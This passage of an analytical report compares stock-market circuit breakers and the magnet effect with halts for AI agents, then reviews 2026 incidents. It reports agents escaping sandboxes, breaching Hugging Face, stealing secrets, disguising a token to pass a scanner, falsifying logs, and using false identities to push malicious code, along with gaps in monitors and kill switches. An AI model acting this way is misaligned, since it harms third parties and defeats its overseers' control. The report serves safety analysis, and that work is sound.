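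Once the breaker closes the market, the optimists cannot sell if bad news arrives. A debt they could manage while trading could then ruin them, so before the market closes they stop borrowing and sell the shares they had bought with borrowed money. Only the pessimists can buy these shares, and they will pay no more than 90. The optimists expect this and start reducing their debts as the price nears the threshold. The price therefore drops before any halt, volatility rises, and a halt becomes more likely.

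The effect is larger when the pessimists are poorer. If each had half the wealth, the price would have been 95 dollars without a breaker, and the closure would have lowered it by 5 dollars instead of 9.

In this model, a tight breaker still makes very large price swings within a day less likely, but it makes moderate swings more common and raises typical volatility. The model can't show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because it leaves out panic and hidden information, the usual reasons for halting a market. A halt in the model also lasts until the end of the day, which is more like China's second threshold than a 15-minute pause.

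Chen and colleagues therefore warn that price records from a market without a breaker will lead to underestimates of how often a new breaker will fire. Ray's ungated logs have the same defect, since they contain no record of what an agent does once a gate is present.

### Tests of the magnet effect

The published version of the model (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds an author, Hao Xing, and an empirical test. The test uses trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measures how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, further falls became more likely, and trading volume went up. These results fit the model, but a market close to the threshold has also fallen a long way that day, and large falls tend to be volatile with or without a breaker.

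*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that reached their own upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3 per cent of the threshold for a market-wide trading halt.

Studies of March 2020 mostly found evidence against a magnet effect. WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, compared stocks on either side of the S&P 500 membership cut-off, before and after the halts. Global Trading reports that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, whereas a magnet effect would have made them hurry. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. In most of them, trading volume fell and the market became steadier near the limit.

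The MWCB Working Group also rejects the magnet effect, but on weaker grounds. It argues that the index had no tendency to settle at 7 per cent, because the S&P 500 turned back after falling 6.07 per cent on 11 March and kept falling after the halt on the days when trading halted. But the index had reached a 6 per cent fall on only five days since the single-stock bands came in, and on four of them it went on to 7 per cent. The magnet effect concerns the approach to the threshold, so the index's path after the halt is a weak test of it.

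The March 2020 halts may be poor evidence of whether traders anticipate halts, because share traders had little time to do so. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy falls overnight, and one of those came after a single second.

The spacing of the thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. In the United States in 1997 and in China in 2016, the second threshold was less than 3 percentage points below the first and closed the market for the day. Both times, the market reached it within half an hour of reopening. In 2020 the second threshold was 6 points below the first and would have paused trading for only another 15 minutes, and the market never reached it. This pattern is consistent with traders fearing an imminent long closure, though the news on those days also differed.

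Chen advises regulators to set thresholds according to a market's normal volatility, and to look for direct signs of dysfunction as well as falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that a halt triggered by volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect.

### Copying the breaker for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers. The mildest response raises the cost of transactions or limits how often particular agents can make requests, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity until someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

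The case for making the first response automatic applies well to AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how a false tweet from a hijacked news account in April 2013 wiped 136 billion dollars off the market in minutes because automated systems traded on it before anyone checked. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to take too many actions for people to approve each one, and suggest that some automated overseers may need the power to stop them. Such agents could take many actions in the minute that CME's staff needed in 2020.

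Coordination also matters. Brugler and Linton's *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) found that halting a single stock did little for trading in that stock but, in falling markets, helped keep trouble from spreading to other stocks. US exchanges can halt together because they share rules, an index and a regulator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. A market-style halt is feasible only in the first two settings, because nobody has the power to order one in the third. Tomašev and colleagues note that even within one system, stopping an agent means tracking down the work it has delegated to others.

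Agents might also anticipate a pause and rush to act before it. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from agents so that the agents cannot game it, whereas stock exchanges publish their thresholds. Secrecy might weaken this magnet effect, but honest users then could not plan around a halt. The simulation of a breaker for purchasing agents could not have shown such a rush, because its agents proposed purchases at fixed rates whether or not a halt was near.

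In markets, every trader sees the same prices, and the exchanges use a single index to decide when to halt. Both advantages are harder to copy in systems of AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that agents on a shared platform affect one another through messages and shared memory. Tomašev and colleagues list possible warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or in the number of new tools they create, but give no thresholds. Even with one well-understood number to watch, the exchanges set the trigger too low in 1997 and too high for 2010.

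Markets can also undo some of what happens during a delay. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts of March 2020. An AI system can't cancel an email once someone has read it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. The bond could go to the injured party if the agent misbehaves, but this would compensate for the harm, not reverse it.

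Checking orders before they reach the market is easier to copy because it needs neither a shared index nor a way to reverse trades. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found no academic scheme for trading with language models that describes pre-trade limits or a kill switch outside the model.

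## Incident reports from AI systems in operation

The public record of incidents involving AI agents is much shorter than the decades of records on stock exchange halts, and the best-documented incidents date from 2026. They happened while organisations were training, testing or internally using models, often with the usual safeguards off, so they can't show how often a commercial product's filters miss something. They are more useful for learning what happens after an alarm.

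### Five incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI tried out in limited internal use. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

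In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and in isolation from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, agents in the same kind of test took over parts of OpenAI's research systems.

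The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience later that month. *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that AISI gave to agents with internet access. Some of the agents took action against real people and organisations, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

The fifth incident happened on 20 September, during a training run in which an OpenAI agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot.

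| Incident | Response in place | Did the action pass through it? | Time to detection | What stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | Sandbox, blocks on single actions | Yes, but the model found ways round | Not published | OpenAI withdrew access | A monitor of whole sessions that can pause them |
| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | Network limits; production safeguards off | Yes, but agents got round the limits | OpenAI traced it on 20 July | Hugging Face contained it; many runs also ended | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring |
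| Attack on OpenAI's systems, 19 July | Alerts to staff | No automatic stop | Alert the same day | Staff, from 5½ hours after the alert | Test blocked, affected systems rebuilt |
| AISI's runs, 25–28 July | General security monitoring; classifiers off | No gate on internet actions | Up to three days | Staff, within an hour of the alert | Network controls, live monitoring planned |
| Training run, 20 September | Web proxy, monitoring, automatic stop | Proxy blocked one route; the agent used another | 15 minutes | Staff, 2½ hours after acknowledging the alert | Two more blocking layers, a wider pause |

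### Alarms that did not stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a shared internal service, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to a security test and identified the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

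The agents' traffic crashed the shared service on 4 July. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had identified, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

This interruption worked like a cooldown that ended too early. Staff restarted the tests after fixing the known weaknesses, without establishing that the agents had no other way out. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or its significance at the time, although on-call staff had identified it eight days before the investigation of 5 July.

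Stopping a test wastes computing time and delays results, but it rarely injures anyone. Stopping is therefore a safe default for most research runs, unlike withholding insulin from a patient. This makes the decision of 27 June look poor, at least in hindsight, and makes research runs a good place for automatic stops.

The monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs in response until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine, and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned security problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

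That alert was about the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's account includes no alert that identified the Hugging Face breach while it was happening. The company traced the breach only when it investigated the later attack and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

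The end of the agents' runs also helped stop the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the attack wound down after many runs terminated on 12 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They could not establish why so many runs ended then. On the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI stopped the breach on purpose.

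The agents' unsanctioned actions in the AISI incident began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then ended every run within an hour. In the delay condition from the proofs, D was up to three days and R was at most an hour, so a faster shutdown would have gained very little. Monitoring the runs live might have stopped the actions days earlier.

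Monitoring flagged the agent in the September training run within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch.

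The agent seems to have done little harm in that time. After a successful test, it sent the chatbot 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from its search task. But the same delay could have been serious with other agents. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read the 956 secrets within two hours and forty minutes of the first alert.

### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI had adopted a stricter standard a month before the September run. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

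A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt much of the Hugging Face attack. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server about eleven and a half hours after they first extracted secrets from one. They then took up to 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI also believes its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

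However, the rule does not bound the delay as the proofs require. The 30 minutes is only a target, and it starts when the monitoring surfaces the activity, not when the agent acts. If the monitor misses an action, the 30 minutes never start. The second half hour also depends on people, and on 27 June the staff let the test continue even though they had received an alert and understood part of what was happening.

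In August, OpenAI was developing software to end an evaluation automatically if the staff it alerted did not respond quickly. Stopping is the right default when staff don't respond in time. The September failure shows why such a mechanism needs regular testing on harmless runs, much as an operator can test a spending limit by setting it very low.

### Blocks the agents got round

Several blocks worked as intended. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. On 20 September, the web proxy blocked another agent's direct request to the chatbot. Both agents then got out by a different route.

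The long-horizon model responded to a block in a similar way. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and stopped the model. The model then disguised the token, and wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

These incidents are closed loops outside the laboratory models of earlier chapters. Each refusal was correct and changed what the agent tried next. Counting correct refusals would make these controls look successful, even though the proxy and network controls covered only some of the paths to the internet.

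In AISI's most serious case, the block that held was run by someone outside the institute. One of the institute's agents proposed malicious code to an open-source project, which accepts outside contributions only after a human maintainer approves them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press for approval. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

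The maintainer was a gate before commit, like the bank that declines a payment the assistant cannot cover. The agent could not add the code on its own, so it had to deceive the maintainer. This puts the defender in a better position but still relies on one person's judgement. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success, often by a narrow margin.

The agent also sent files and messages directly to people, without any gate in between. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Such caution can prevent injury after a message arrives, but the institute could not control whether the recipient would be careful.

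The long-horizon model's public submission shows how little a late response can undo. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The submission disclosed a useful training method, which probably hurt nobody except perhaps OpenAI.

### A monitor that can pause a session

After withdrawing the long-horizon model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions, to address harm that arises only when several acceptable-looking steps combine. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions and gave users a clearer view of its actions.

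To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It did not publish the number of replays or the share of misaligned actions caught. The model would not necessarily misbehave again in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour does not prove that a safeguard prevented it.

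In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out and never took effect. OpenAI seems to have based the rating partly on that outcome. The rating is hard to accept, because a test of a gate should judge the action the gate let through, and the next such command might run.

The user's decision to resume acts as a second detector, which can also be wrong. A user waiting for a result has a reason to assume the alarm was false. OpenAI doesn't report how often users resumed paused sessions or how often they were right to do so.

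It does say that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Without a rate, outsiders can't tell how often the monitor interrupted good sessions. None of the five incident accounts gives a wrong-block rate for a monitor in use. The closest production figure is still the share of live traffic that Anthropic's text filter would have refused in its shadow deployment, and that filter did not evaluate agents' actions.

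OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored the model. That is encouraging, but the monitor may have failed to detect some circumventions, and it is one of the main ways the company would find out about them.

### What tests with the safeguards off can show

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested auto-review, one of the production safeguards that had been off, on records of some of the runs. Auto-review is an action gate in which another model examines any tool call that needs special permissions. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record examined.

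Blocking most attempts may not be enough when many agents work together. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents shared stolen credentials and working methods, so one agent's success could help all the others. Suppose 700 agents each attempt the same step once and a gate fails to block one attempt in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50 per cent.

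The defender had an advantage in the calculation about weapons when an attack was long. Sharing results also removes much of that advantage, because any member of the group can supply a missing step.

The stored records also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. OpenAI's other preliminary result partly avoids this problem because it comes from new runs. When models ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its level under a generic setup. But Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a small rate could leave some attackers.

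AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop misuse for hacking, so that it could measure what the models could do. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
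|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares are less precise than they look. Most of the behaviour came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, which is too few to rule out this behaviour in any of them.

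These runs show that the models could take such actions without being told to deceive people, and they show what a safeguard might have to catch. We can't estimate the classifiers' miss rate from these runs, because the classifiers didn't evaluate any of the actions. They might have flagged all 19 actions or only those that resembled hacking. A filter trained to detect cyberattacks may miss a polite request, sent under a false identity, for a maintainer to approve code.

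AISI could learn more by running the classifiers over the saved records to estimate how many of the original actions they catch, and then repeating the challenge with the classifiers active to see what the agents do after a refusal. Ideally, both tests would use a simulated internet.

The challenge itself may have made the behaviour more common. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. OpenAI found a similar pattern. Its security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that unsolved group. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed, so fixing the tasks would not remove the need for a gate.

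### Pausing the whole company

The strongest response in these incidents was OpenAI's decision to stop much of its research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

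People decided on these pauses after the harm had occurred, so the pauses could not have bounded the original incident, but they gave OpenAI time to change its systems before another one. New isolation requirements and much wider monitoring followed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covers.

The September incident, about a month after the announcement, revealed another gap in the isolation and a defective stop. However, monitoring detected the agent in 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI had taken nine days to trace the Hugging Face breach. The comparison is loose because the incidents differed so much, but it suggests that the August changes improved detection more than response.

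OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences with further attacks. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what it did.

Ending a pause when the evidence supports it is safer than ending it on a set date, provided the evidence covers more than the last failure. In early July, OpenAI had repaired a known weakness, restarted its tests, and lost control again in a different way. The September conditions at least required a wider search.

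OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI's own testers to find these problems, but they are still a reason not to treat "offline" as a guarantee of isolation.

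In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Consistent with that view, OpenAI by November no longer relied on isolation alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Removing internet access limits what an agent can do even when no detector recognises its intentions.

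### Safety cases for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous.

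The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Judging by the September run, operating practices matter as much as technical safeguards. OpenAI says its safety case for that run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, the agent kept running for hours.

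A useful safety case would therefore also have to state how quickly the run stops after an alert, what stops it if the automatic mechanism fails, and when somebody last tested both. This information may be wrong, but a reviewer can at least challenge a stated stopping time, and the company can compare it with what happened in an incident. OpenAI wrote its proposal as a guideline for itself and its industry, so its effect depends on who can refuse permission when the safety case is weak.

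### How much the reports reveal

Most of these facts come from the organisations that lost control of the agents. Those organisations have the best records, but also the strongest interest in a favourable account. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a partial check. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free computing credits and could remove confidential information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

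Wijk and colleagues were not asked to review OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not check the claims in its technical report. The alert and shutdown times for 19 July therefore come from OpenAI alone. In about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record on a small scale, by making one command appear as another. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. The two accounts may both be right if the monitors read a different log, but a monitor that reads falsified records can't be relied on to trigger a stop.

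AISI's report is unusually helpful because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures. It is a self-report, and AISI plans to have METR review the incident. Press accounts such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* repeat AISI's figures without independently confirming them.

Failures are also more likely than successes to become public. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the incident could hardly have stayed private. An action gate that refuses a harmful command usually produces only one line in a log. If a company had blocked 10,000 serious attempts and missed five, the public record might contain only the five.

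Incident reports can also undercount failures, because some go unnoticed. AISI found its incident when one agent's traffic happened to trigger a general alarm, and it is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. To estimate how well blocking works, the logs would also need to include the harmful actions that gates blocked, the acceptable ones they blocked by mistake, and the total number of actions they checked.
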